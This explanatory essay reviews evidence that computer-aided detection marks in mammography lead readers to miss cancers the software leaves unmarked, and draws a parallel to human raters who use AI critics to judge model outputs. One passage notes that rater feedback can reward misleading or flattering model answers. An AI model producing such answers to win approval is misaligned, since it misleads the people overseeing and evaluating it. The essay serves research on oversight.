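# Computer-aided detection in mammography as a precedent for deference to AI critiques

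## Mammogram screening, computer marks and AI critics

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader to judge. Radiologists in the United States have been able to use it on mammograms (breast X-rays) since 1998, and ten years later most American screening mammograms went through it. Researchers have studied the results at length, and their work bears on whether an aid that points out some faults makes people worse at finding the rest. The same question matters to AI companies, which are trying out models that list the flaws in another model's answer for the person who has to judge it.

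Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, borrow the term *error of omission* from studies of pilots. Someone makes this error when they have evidence of a problem in front of them but fail to act because the machine did not highlight it. It is one form of automation bias, which means giving an automated aid's output, or lack of output, more weight than it deserves.

### Reading a screening mammogram

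Screening means X-raying women who have no symptoms. A case normally consists of four images, two views of each breast, and the reader searches them for masses, distortions and tiny specks of calcium (microcalcifications) that can indicate cancer. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as more X-ray views, ultrasound or a biopsy. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

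Some screening programmes use double reading, in which two people read each case separately. In the programme studied in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, two radiologists read each of 22,673 cases. A consensus conference discussed the 6.3% in which at least one of them had noticed something. It recalled 3.1% of the women, and the programme found about five cancers per 1,000. American practices mostly rely on one radiologist. In its 2002 *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Second Look, a CAD system, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the gain in sensitivity from double reading at 5% to 15% but noted that few practices did it. This made software that could stand in for the second reader appealing.

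Cancer is rare among women who come for screening. The official US figures in *Benchmarks for Cancers for Screening Mammography* cover about 3.3 million examinations from 1996 to 2005, in which readers found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The table below shows results for 1,000 women, rounded to whole numbers. It uses the slightly higher rates for American digital mammography between 2011 and 2018 reported in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023).

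| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosed within a year | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No cancer diagnosed within a year | 98 | 896 | 994 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that readers catch, which is 5 of 6 in the table, or 83%. Onega and colleagues report 87.6%, and the difference is due to rounding. *Specificity* is the share of healthy women whom readers correctly do not recall, which is 896 of 994, or 90%. Only 5 of the 103 recalled women have cancer, and a radiologist reads about 200 cases for every cancer found.

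A woman with cancer whom the reader did not recall has an *interval cancer*, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Such cancers are only partly the reader's fault. *Retrospective observation on contribution and limitations of screening for breast cancer* classifies 240 of them in Korea by what the earlier mammogram had shown. In 78 cases it had shown no sign of cancer, so no aid could have found the cancer on that image. In another 78 it had shown minimal signs, and in 84 it had already given grounds for suspicion.

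Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled, as the reader's threshold for recall moves from strict to lax. The *area under the ROC curve* is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for one who separates cancer from non-cancer perfectly. It equals the chance that the reader would find a randomly chosen cancer case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is useful for judging software aids because an aid can raise sensitivity just by making readers more willing to recall women, which moves them along the same curve. A larger area means they have become better at telling cancer from non-cancer.

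### What early CAD did

The FDA approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers routine screening caught, readers missed about 20 that were found later. About ten of the 20 had looked benign. The other ten or so had cancerous features that the reader overlooked. Computer marks can help with this second kind of miss.

Manufacturers kept their exact algorithms secret, but FDA's summary for Second Look gives the outline:

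1. An operator feeds the films into a scanner, which converts them to digital images with a laser.
2. A calcification detector filters the image to intensify small bright spots, checks the shape of each one and groups the suspicious ones. A cluster needs more than three specks, each within 3 millimetres of another.
3. A mass detector works on a coarser copy of the image. It picks out bright, roughly round regions and compares their size and shape with reference values.
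4. A classifier scores every detection for its likelihood of malignancy, in the context of all the other detections in the case, and keeps the highest-scoring set.
5. The system prints a sheet with small copies of the images, with rectangles around the clusters and ellipses around the possible masses.

These symbols are the *marks*. They don't include a diagnosis or reasons. The radiologist goes back to the original film, looks at the marked spot and decides.

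An aid's *coverage* is the share of all real faults that it points out. Second Look marked 791 of 930 cancers (85%) that radiologists had already found through screening. The manufacturer also ran it on 177 older mammograms whose original readers had missed a cancer that at least one of three reviewing radiologists thought worth following up. It marked 62.7% of those cancers, so its coverage was lower on the cancers for which a reader would want help. Coverage also varied with the type of cancer. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* cites a review in which CAD marked 98% to 99% of malignant microcalcifications but only 75% to 89% of other cancers, and in some cases as few as 50%. Only 15% to 20% of the cancers that screening detects appear as microcalcifications.

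An *unmarked cancer* is one that the software did not mark. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) point out in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that this can happen in two ways. The software may leave the whole case blank, or it may mark harmless tissue but not the cancer.

Most of the marks were on harmless tissue. Alberdi and colleagues cite an average of 2.06 marks per case for the ImageChecker. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 marks, and even if the software marked all six cancers in both views, only 12 would be correct. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) consider the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Readers would then find about one extra cancer per 1,000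 women, but they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

Radiologists can come to rely on the software even though its marks are usually wrong, because they also learn from experience that an area it leaves unmarked nearly always has no cancer. If six in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software marks around 85% of cancers, it misses about one cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists therefore get very little practice at catching its omissions.

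FDA approved both systems for *second-look reading*, in which the radiologist reads the images unaided, then looks at the marks and revises if needed. The marks cannot cause a miss if the radiologist first reads exactly as they would without the software and then uses the marks only to add findings. This is presumably why FDA could state that Second Look did not increase the potential for missed lesions when radiologists used it as labelled.

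The weak premise is that radiologists do the first reading as carefully as they would if no marks were coming. With Second Look, little beyond the instructions protected that reading. The operator put the printed sheet in the case folder before the radiologist's review, so the radiologist had to choose not to look at it first, and a busy reader knew that a machine had already checked the same films. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, FDA did tell radiologists not to disregard a finding just because CAD had left it unmarked. Experiments can test whether people can follow that instruction.

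### Approval, payment and uptake

FDA based its 1998 approval on the manufacturer's own clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The agency announced that radiologists detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, up from about 80 without it. Practices were still slow to adopt it. According to Lehman and colleagues, radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001.

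Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, then started to pay extra for computer-aided detection (CAD). The *Medicare Intermediary Manual* (2001), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allowed providers to bill CAD from 1 January 2002 as an add-on to a screening mammogram, but not on its own. *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) reported that the add-on was worth $17.14 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003.

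By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010) found higher use in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%), and attributed the growth to radiologists' wish to detect more cancers. The timing suggests that the fee also contributed. By 2012 the share was 83% in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied.

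Lehman and colleagues estimated that computer-aided detection cost more than $400 million a year. That is probably too low. Their co-author Diana Miglioretti explains in Group Health Research Institute's *computer aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* that the estimate assumes Medicare's later rate of $7 per examination, about a third of what many private insurers paid. Little evidence supported the spending, and large studies of routine screening later found no net gain in accuracy.

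### Raters and AI critics

A *rater* is a person who judges AI outputs, often to supply training or evaluation data. Training a model on these judgements makes it produce more of the kinds of answer that raters score highly, and rewards any flaws they miss along with the rest of the answer. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that once outputs become too hard for people to evaluate, human feedback may reward answers that only look good, including misleading or flattering ones.

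Even single sentences are hard to check. Jain and colleagues showed online participants individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. The participants could search the web, and they got through about 25 sentences an hour. Without AI help, they agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time. A rater checking a whole report or a long computer program has many more places to look and isn't told which ones need attention.

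An *AI critic* is a model that points out flaws in another model's output to help a rater judge it. Suppose a rater has to judge a two-page answer about pension tax. The critic correctly flags a wrong date and a misquoted rule, but it also objects to a correct figure and doesn't mention that the answer leaves out an important exception. The rater has to confirm the two good criticisms, reject the bad one and find the missing exception without help. A radiologist with a sheet of computer marks is in a similar position, although a critique, unlike a mark, usually comes with an argument.

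| Mammography with CAD | Rating with an AI critic |
|---|---|
| Mammogram | Model's output |
| Radiologist | Rater |
| Cancer | Flaw |
| Mark | Critique |
| False mark on healthy tissue | Mistaken criticism of something sound |
| Unmarked cancer | Unmentioned flaw |
| Decision to recall or pass | Decision to mark down or approve |

The same arithmetic governs both columns. Write *c* for the aid's coverage, *G* for the gain in sensitivity on the faults it points out, and *L* for the loss in sensitivity on the faults it leaves out. The aid then changes overall sensitivity by

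*c* × *G* − (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an aid points out 80% of faults, and that people using it find 5 percentage points more of those faults but 20 points fewer of the rest. Overall sensitivity stays the same, because the gain adds 4 points (80% of 5) and the loss subtracts 4 (20% of 20). A study that reports only overall sensitivity would not show this loss. To detect it, researchers have to score marked and unmarked cancers separately and compare each score with how readers do on the same cancers without the software.

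## Reader experiments on cancers the software left unmarked

A British trial of the ImageChecker makes this comparison possible, although the researchers ran it to find out whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each case. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, found no significant benefit. A group at City University in London then analysed the trial's data and ran two experiments of its own, and much of the evidence on unmarked cancers comes from that work.

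### The UK trial

Fifty readers took part: 30 consultant radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read mammograms, and five breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases twice, once with marks and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had caught 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists classed as misses after reviewing the earlier films.

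Readers examined the films on a viewer and had a paper copy of each case, on which they circled and graded anything suspicious and recorded whether they would recall the woman. In the CAD sessions, the paper copy also showed the software's marks. The researchers told readers to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the marks, so this was second-look reading, but only that instruction kept readers from looking at the marks first.

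Neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. Taylor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 35 readers, in which sensitivity was 81% with the marks and 78% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their economic analysis found that CAD made screening more expensive.

An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks helped them with some cancers and hindered them with others. To find out which, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, split the 60 cancers into 45 that the software had marked correctly and 15 that it had left unmarked. Readers' sensitivity in each group was as follows:

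| Cancers | Without CAD | With CAD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 correctly marked | 86.0% | 87.6% | +1.6 |
| 15 unmarked | 42.9% | 40.6% | −2.3 |
| All 60 | 75.3% | 75.8% | +0.5 |

At 75% coverage, a gain of 1.6 points on marked cancers and a loss of 2.3 points on unmarked ones give a net gain of 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 0.6 points, which matches the bottom row apart from rounding. The changes are small, and neither the gain nor the loss is statistically significant on its own.

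Without CAD, readers caught 86% of the cancers that the software would have marked but only 43% of those it would have missed. People and software tended to miss the same cancers, so in the studies that follow, a low score on unmarked cancers doesn't by itself show that CAD made readers miss them.

The effect in the trial is clearer when each reader's decisions with CAD are compared with the same reader's unaided decisions, counting only those that changed. On unmarked cancers, the decision with CAD was worse 89 times and better 73 times. On correctly marked cancers, it was worse 113 times and better 147 times. If the software's output had made no difference, the ratio of worse to better decisions would have been about the same in both groups, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

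Those counts also show that readers were inconsistent. In 113 instances a reader recalled a woman with cancer when working unaided, but then did not recall her when the software had correctly marked the cancer. Much of this is probably ordinary variation between two readings of the same films. But readers also dismissed correct marks, which is understandable when most marks are false. Sensitivity rose by half a point with the software, whereas Alberdi and colleagues calculated that it would have risen by 10.5 points if readers had acted on every correct mark and otherwise read as before.

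The clearest change in the data was in healthy women. When the software left a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked, readers wrongly recalled her 9.7% of the time, down from 15.5% without CAD. Readers were treating the absence of marks as reassurance, which spared some of these women an unnecessary recall. The same habit could lead readers to miss a cancer that the software left unmarked.

Recall decisions measure this only roughly, because one cancer usually shows up in more than one place on the four images, and a reader can overlook one sign but still recall the woman because of another. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used the paper forms to determine what each reader had circled. It concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, in which an expert radiologist identified 82 separate signs of malignancy. The software had correctly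 marked 48 of these signs. With CAD, readers circled those 48 signs 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and the other 34 signs 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, but the overall fall of about one point was not.

The forms also show that in about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had circled only harmless tissue or had judged it more suspicious than the cancer. Any study that scores whole cases counts these recalls as successes. Their number was the same with CAD as without it (196), but they add noise to every sensitivity figure in this section that comes from recall decisions.

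The 2008 analysis calls for caution because a single expert decided where the cancers were, and the researchers were exploring data from a trial whose result they already knew. Still, the marks clearly influenced readers, who also circled falsely marked areas 12.3 points more often when they could see the marks.

### An experiment with 20 unmarked cancers

The trial contained few unmarked cancers, and only one or two in each set of 60 cases had no marks at all. So Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set for their 2004 study in which CAD failed far more often. R2 Technology supplied 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, from the stock it used to train its software. The software had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only harmless tissue in another 11 cancer cases, and placed no marks on the remaining 9.

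Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new cases with CAD. The researchers wanted the session to seem no different from the trial, so they kept the size of the set, the share of false marks and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before, and did not mention that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers.

At first the researchers only wanted to estimate how often people err when CAD does, and they did not plan a comparison with unaided reading. But the readers' sensitivity was 52%, against 76% with CAD in the trial, and the researchers could not tell whether the missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were very hard to detect. So they recruited 19 other readers and gave them the same 60 cases without CAD. This group's sensitivity was 68%.

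| | Read with CAD (20 readers) | Read without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers in cases marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers in cases with no mark at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy cases (30), correctly passed | 90% | 86% |

Both explanations were partly right. The cancers were hard to detect, since even the unaided group scored well below the usual 80% or so. But readers with CAD did worse still, and the gap was largest on cases where the software had placed no marks. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for both kinds of unmarked cancer but not for correctly marked cancers.

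Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from the unaided group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was. Based on their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Two of these six had been recalled by none of the 20 readers with CAD, but one had been recalled by six of the 19 unaided readers and the other by four. If the two cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers recalled them by luck, because of something harmless elsewhere on the films.

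Excluding the six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For cancers in blank cases it was 33% against 54%, and for those in cases marked only in the wrong place, 55% against 67%. All three differences remained significant. But the largest is now based on only five cancers, so its exact size may depend a good deal on which five they were.

The lack of random assignment is a more awkward problem. Alberdi and colleagues would have liked to assign readers to the two groups at random, but they only thought of the unaided group after seeing the first result. The two groups had similar experience, and the group with CAD included more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so it was hardly less qualified. But it may have been less inclined to recall women. It passed more of the healthy women and caught fewer cancers even when the software had marked them correctly. Neither difference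 is significant, but a general reluctance to recall would produce both.

A crude correction treats the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers as a general difference between the groups and subtracts it from the other gaps. With the six doubtful cancers excluded, this leaves 12 points on the blank cases and 3 points on the cases with marks only in the wrong place. The correction may be too large, because CAD itself could have made readers stricter, as it apparently did with blank healthy cases in the trial, and the subtraction would then remove part of the effect under study. Even with the correction, the gap on blank cases stands out, but the evidence about wrongly placed marks is weak.

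The unusual number of CAD failures in the test set makes the overall fall from 68% to 52% a poor guide to ordinary practice, where unmarked cancers are a much smaller share of the total. This is a better objection than one critics often make of laboratory studies, that half the cases in a test set have cancer, compared with under 1% in real screening. The high share of cancers does not explain the difference between the two groups, because both read the same cases.

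It is a weaker objection to the separate figures for unmarked cancers. Readers had learned in the trial that the software caught most cancers, and they came to the experiment trusting it. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought the marks had become more useful because there were fewer distracting ones. In the set they had just read, the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. A radiologist in a clinic has even less chance of noticing a missed cancer, since it may take a year or more to come to light.

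The size of the loss remains uncertain. The trial and the 2004 experiment used the same software and drew readers from the same pool, but the estimated loss on unmarked cancers was about 2 points in the trial and, depending on the type of case and the correction, 3 to 25 points in the experiment. The trial had the better design because each reader served as their own control. The later experiment had many more blank cases, where most of the loss seems to occur.

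Either loss is small in absolute terms across screening as a whole. If the software leaves about one cancer unmarked per 1,000 women screened, a loss of 20 percentage points in readers' detection of those cancers would cause about one extra missed cancer per 5,000 women, and a loss of 2 points about one per 50,000. But the gain on marked cancers in the trial, which was the reason for using the software, was also tiny.

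*Testing the Effect of Computer-Assisted Detection on Interpretive Performance in Screening Mammography* (Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, 2006) reports an American experiment in which 19 radiologists read 341 cases with and without CAD. Average sensitivity was nearly the same without CAD (63.2%) as with it (62.0%), but the average again hid opposite effects. CAD helped readers on the masses it marked and hindered them on the masses it left unmarked. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which compared cues of different quality, as strong support for the idea that wrong output biases readers.

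### Less search or a change of mind

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues described two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. Readers may search a case without marks less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or they may notice an ambiguous shadow and decide that it is harmless because it has no mark. In that second case they are using CAD to judge what a shadow means, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to places worth examining.

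Some evidence for reinterpretation comes from observing readers at work. Members of the group spent about a month watching them, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. One reader said of a marked area in a dense breast that without the mark "I'd probably let it go". It did not look like a mass to her, but she thought she would recall the woman, so she was using the mark to settle a question of judgement. Other readers took the absence of a mark as evidence against recall. Over time, readers also formed beliefs about what the software would mark, and interpreted its output accordingly.

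By 2005 Alberdi and colleagues leaned towards reinterpretation. They called reduced attention plausible but said they had found no evidence of it in the trial or in the later experiments. This lack of evidence is only a weak argument against reduced attention, because none of these studies used eye-tracking to record where readers looked. The analysis of the paper forms does not settle the matter either, because a reader may leave a shadow uncircled after seeing and dismissing it, or because they never noticed it.

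The distinction affects the remedy. Readers who search less need a reason to keep searching, and the 2005 paper suggests inserting made-up cases with wrong CAD output often enough to remind them what the software's errors look like. Readers who reinterpret need to know how much weight to give a missing mark. The paper suggests giving them a rule of thumb, because disregarding missing marks altogether may be psychologically impossible.

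In second-look reading, a missing mark can do harm after the first look only if readers revise their judgments. Cole and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection Systems on Radiologist Accuracy With Digital Mammography*, found that radiologists rarely changed their minds after seeing CAD output. This is the main evidence that such harm is uncommon, because if readers hardly ever revise, a missing mark can't lead them to dismiss many cancers they had already found.

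This result is narrow, though. When researchers compare a reader's decisions before and after seeing the marks, both decisions rest on the same unaided search. If readers search less thoroughly because they expect help, both scores fall equally and the comparison shows no difference. Readers who rarely change their minds after seeing the marks also get little benefit from the correct ones.

### Stronger and weaker readers

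CAD could also suit some readers better than others. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the UK trial to look for such differences. They scored each reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without CAD. The researchers also scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who did not recall it when working without CAD. They fitted a statistical model that used the two scores to predict how likely a given reader was to recall a given cancer with and without marks.

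In the model, CAD appeared to help weaker readers with easy cancers and hinder strong readers with hard ones. To check this against the raw data, the researchers split readers and cancers into groups at the points where the model's results seemed to change. For the 44 weaker readers, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The original trial report had found no evidence that CAD affected stronger and weaker readers differently.

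There are good reasons to discount the second figure, alarming as it looks. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, which makes a striking contrast easier to find. Without CAD, the six readers made only 89 usable decisions about hard cancers and got 36 right, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points amounts to about 13 decisions.

Regression to the mean is another problem. The six readers were classed as the strongest because they did well without CAD, and part of any top score is luck. They would be expected to do worse on a second reading of the same cases, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. That is only partly reassuring, since the correlation was close to significance and the contrast concerns a small subset of the cancers.

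Their 2008 analysis of individual signs offers a better check, because it rated readers on their combined results with and without CAD. It again found a negative effect among the best 10% to 20% of readers, but on moderately difficult signs that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that strong readers may find the marks distracting, or may have learned from the many false marks to be less suspicious of a borderline area that has one. So the strongest readers may well do somewhat worse with CAD, but this isn't clear evidence about unmarked cancers. In the 2013 analysis, the researchers found no significant effect on the strongest readers when they looked at marked and unmarked cancers separately.

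### Newer AI

The ImageChecker dates from the 1990s. Current systems make fewer errors and usually attach a score or a grade to what they find, so readers may respond to them differently. Recent experiments suggest that readers still follow wrong output, and that a grade can be harder to resist than a bare mark.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how suggested grades affect radiologists' own grading. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from clearly benign to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms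 that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers were misled less often, but they too got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns presumably combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the experiment had no unaided condition to separate the two. A wrong grade is also not closely comparable to a missing mark, because it makes a positive claim about the whole case, whereas a missing mark leaves the reader to infer that an area is fine.

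Having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's advice offers limited protection when that advice is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues altered some of the AI's advice. When radiologists saw the advice before reading, they followed the altered version in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the images first, they abandoned a correct first impression for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Adding explanations roughly halved both rates. These radiologists changed their minds far more readily than those in Cole and colleagues' study, possibly because they saw a recommendation rather than only marks, as with CAD.

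*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a British eye-tracking study, is the closest modern counterpart to the 2004 experiment. Ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without help, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The system scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored at least 10. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

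On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader caught ten of them unaided and five or six with the AI. The same ten readers supplied both figures, although *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) refers to "unassisted radiologists" and those who used AI, which sounds like two groups. Using the same readers avoids the main weakness of the 2004 experiment, in which different people read with and without CAD.

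The fixed order is another weakness. Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. In the second session, readers recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although false marks would be expected to increase recalls. Readers who had become less willing to recall women by the second session would catch fewer of the cancers the AI left unmarked and also recall fewer healthy women, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found.

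The AI's scores suggest another explanation. A figure in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three false marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in this case for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A mark with a score of 10 draws attention to an area, but the score also indicates low suspicion. If readers took low scores as reassurance, and took unmarked areas the same way, the AI could have lowered recalls of both kinds without any general drift. An experiment that varied the order, as the UK trial did, could distinguish between the two explanations.

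According to Hall, the researchers also listed other limits, including the use of a single company's software and readers who had little experience of working with AI. That inexperience makes the result more surprising, because these readers had much less time to learn to trust the software. In the 2004 study, readers had built up that trust over many cases, and the researchers could blame it for the misses.

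Taib and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. The obvious way to do this is to lower the score at which a mark appears, but that produces more marks. The researchers warned against that too, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna also warned that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that performs well may not notice when an update to it, or to the X-ray machine, makes it worse. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases. The 2004 questionnaires support her concern, since several readers did not notice a far larger drop in performance.

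Newer AI can still improve readers' average performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with breast cancer, and their mean area under the ROC curve was higher with AI than without. The average can rise even if readers do worse on unmarked cancers, provided that the AI marks enough of the others. If the AI marked 95% of cancers, a gain of 2 points on those would outweigh a loss of 30 points on the rest.

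## Visual-search experiments: where people look when some targets are marked

The British mammogram studies did not record where readers looked, and the cancers their software missed were also hard for people to find. Psychologists who study visual search, or how people look for one thing among many, can avoid both problems. They make their own images and decide how many targets an aid marks and how many false marks it adds. They can choose which targets to mark without regard to difficulty, so that marked and unmarked targets are equally hard to find on average. An eye tracker shows whether someone who missed a target ever looked at it.

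These experiments are less realistic than clinical reading because most participants are untrained volunteers looking at simpler images. Radiologists could hardly replace them in the longer experiments. At the US rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would have to read some 17,000 cases to see 100 cancers. Volunteers can get through 5,000 of the simpler images in a few sessions, and the experimenter can put a cancer in as many of them as needed.

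### A letter T among Ls

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, used a camera to track people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls. They compared unaided search with search using a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

In the first experiment, people found 81% of the targets without the aid. When they used it, they found 97% of the targets it marked but only 56% of those it didn't. The unmarked targets were no harder to find than the others, so difficulty can't explain the drop from 81% to 56%.

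With 75% of targets marked, those figures mean people using the aid found about 87% of all targets, six percentage points more than without it. But their overall discrimination, a measure that also takes false alarms into account, did not improve significantly. In AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, Drew said the losses on unmarked targets roughly cancelled the gains on marked ones, even though the team had designed the aid to be comparable to a good commercial system.

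The eye movements show how the loss occurred. Total search time did not change, but people spent much more of it on marked areas and less on the rest of the display. They had never looked at a larger share of the unmarked targets they missed. This is the direct evidence of reduced search that Alberdi and colleagues had looked for in 2005 and not found.

The second experiment used letters that were easy to see but hard to tell apart, and the aid suggested which of them was the T. This time, the aid did not make people miss more unmarked targets. If people had been treating a missing mark as evidence that a letter was not a T, they should have missed more unmarked Ts here too. So the extra misses in the first experiment probably happened because people stopped searching before they reached the target.

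Mammograms contain both kinds of problem, since some cancers are hidden in dense tissue and others are visible but look harmless. Drew and colleagues' results predict that an aid will make readers miss more of the hidden cancers it leaves unmarked. The results are only slightly more reassuring about visible cancers, because the volunteers judging letters, unlike the readers in the British trial, had little time to form beliefs about what the software would mark and why.

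### Rare targets

In most laboratory searches, half the displays contain a target. Cancer is far rarer in screening, and rarity by itself makes people miss more targets, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment that made the effect well known. People searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

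The effect has two main explanations, and both may be right. People who rarely find anything stop searching each display sooner, and they want more evidence before they report a target. Both habits are reasonable, since "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer.

The evidence that the effect occurs in clinics is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal workload of a screening service over six months. The readers missed more of these cancers than they did when cancers were common. Other research, on chest images, found that prevalence hardly affected the area under the ROC curve. Both results can be true, because a reader who wants more evidence before reporting a cancer will miss more cancers even if the area under the curve stays the same.

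Kunar and colleagues then tested how marks affect searches when targets are rare. They pasted an image of a cancerous mass into real mammograms that had shown no cancer, and taught 24 volunteers to recognise it. Each volunteer judged 5,000 images, of which 100 (2%) contained the cancer. A red box served as the CAD mark. Of the 100 cancer images, 60 had the box around the cancer, 20 had it in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The researchers told the volunteers that the box would probably show them the cancer if there was one, but could be wrong or absent.

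Later experiments made the task harder by using four different cancers and four benign masses, so volunteers no longer knew exactly what to look for. The table shows the percentage of cancers volunteers missed. The unaided figures come from separate groups.

| | One kind of cancer | Four cancers and four benign masses |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Aid marked the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
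| Aid marked only the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Aid marked nothing | 25.8% | 16.3% |

In the simpler task, volunteers with the aid missed 25.8% of the cancers on images without a box, about two and a half times the unaided rate. The difference was statistically significant, and Kunar and colleagues attribute it to over-reliance on the aid. But the aided group judged 5,000 images at this prevalence and the unaided group only 1,000, so boredom may account for some of the difference.

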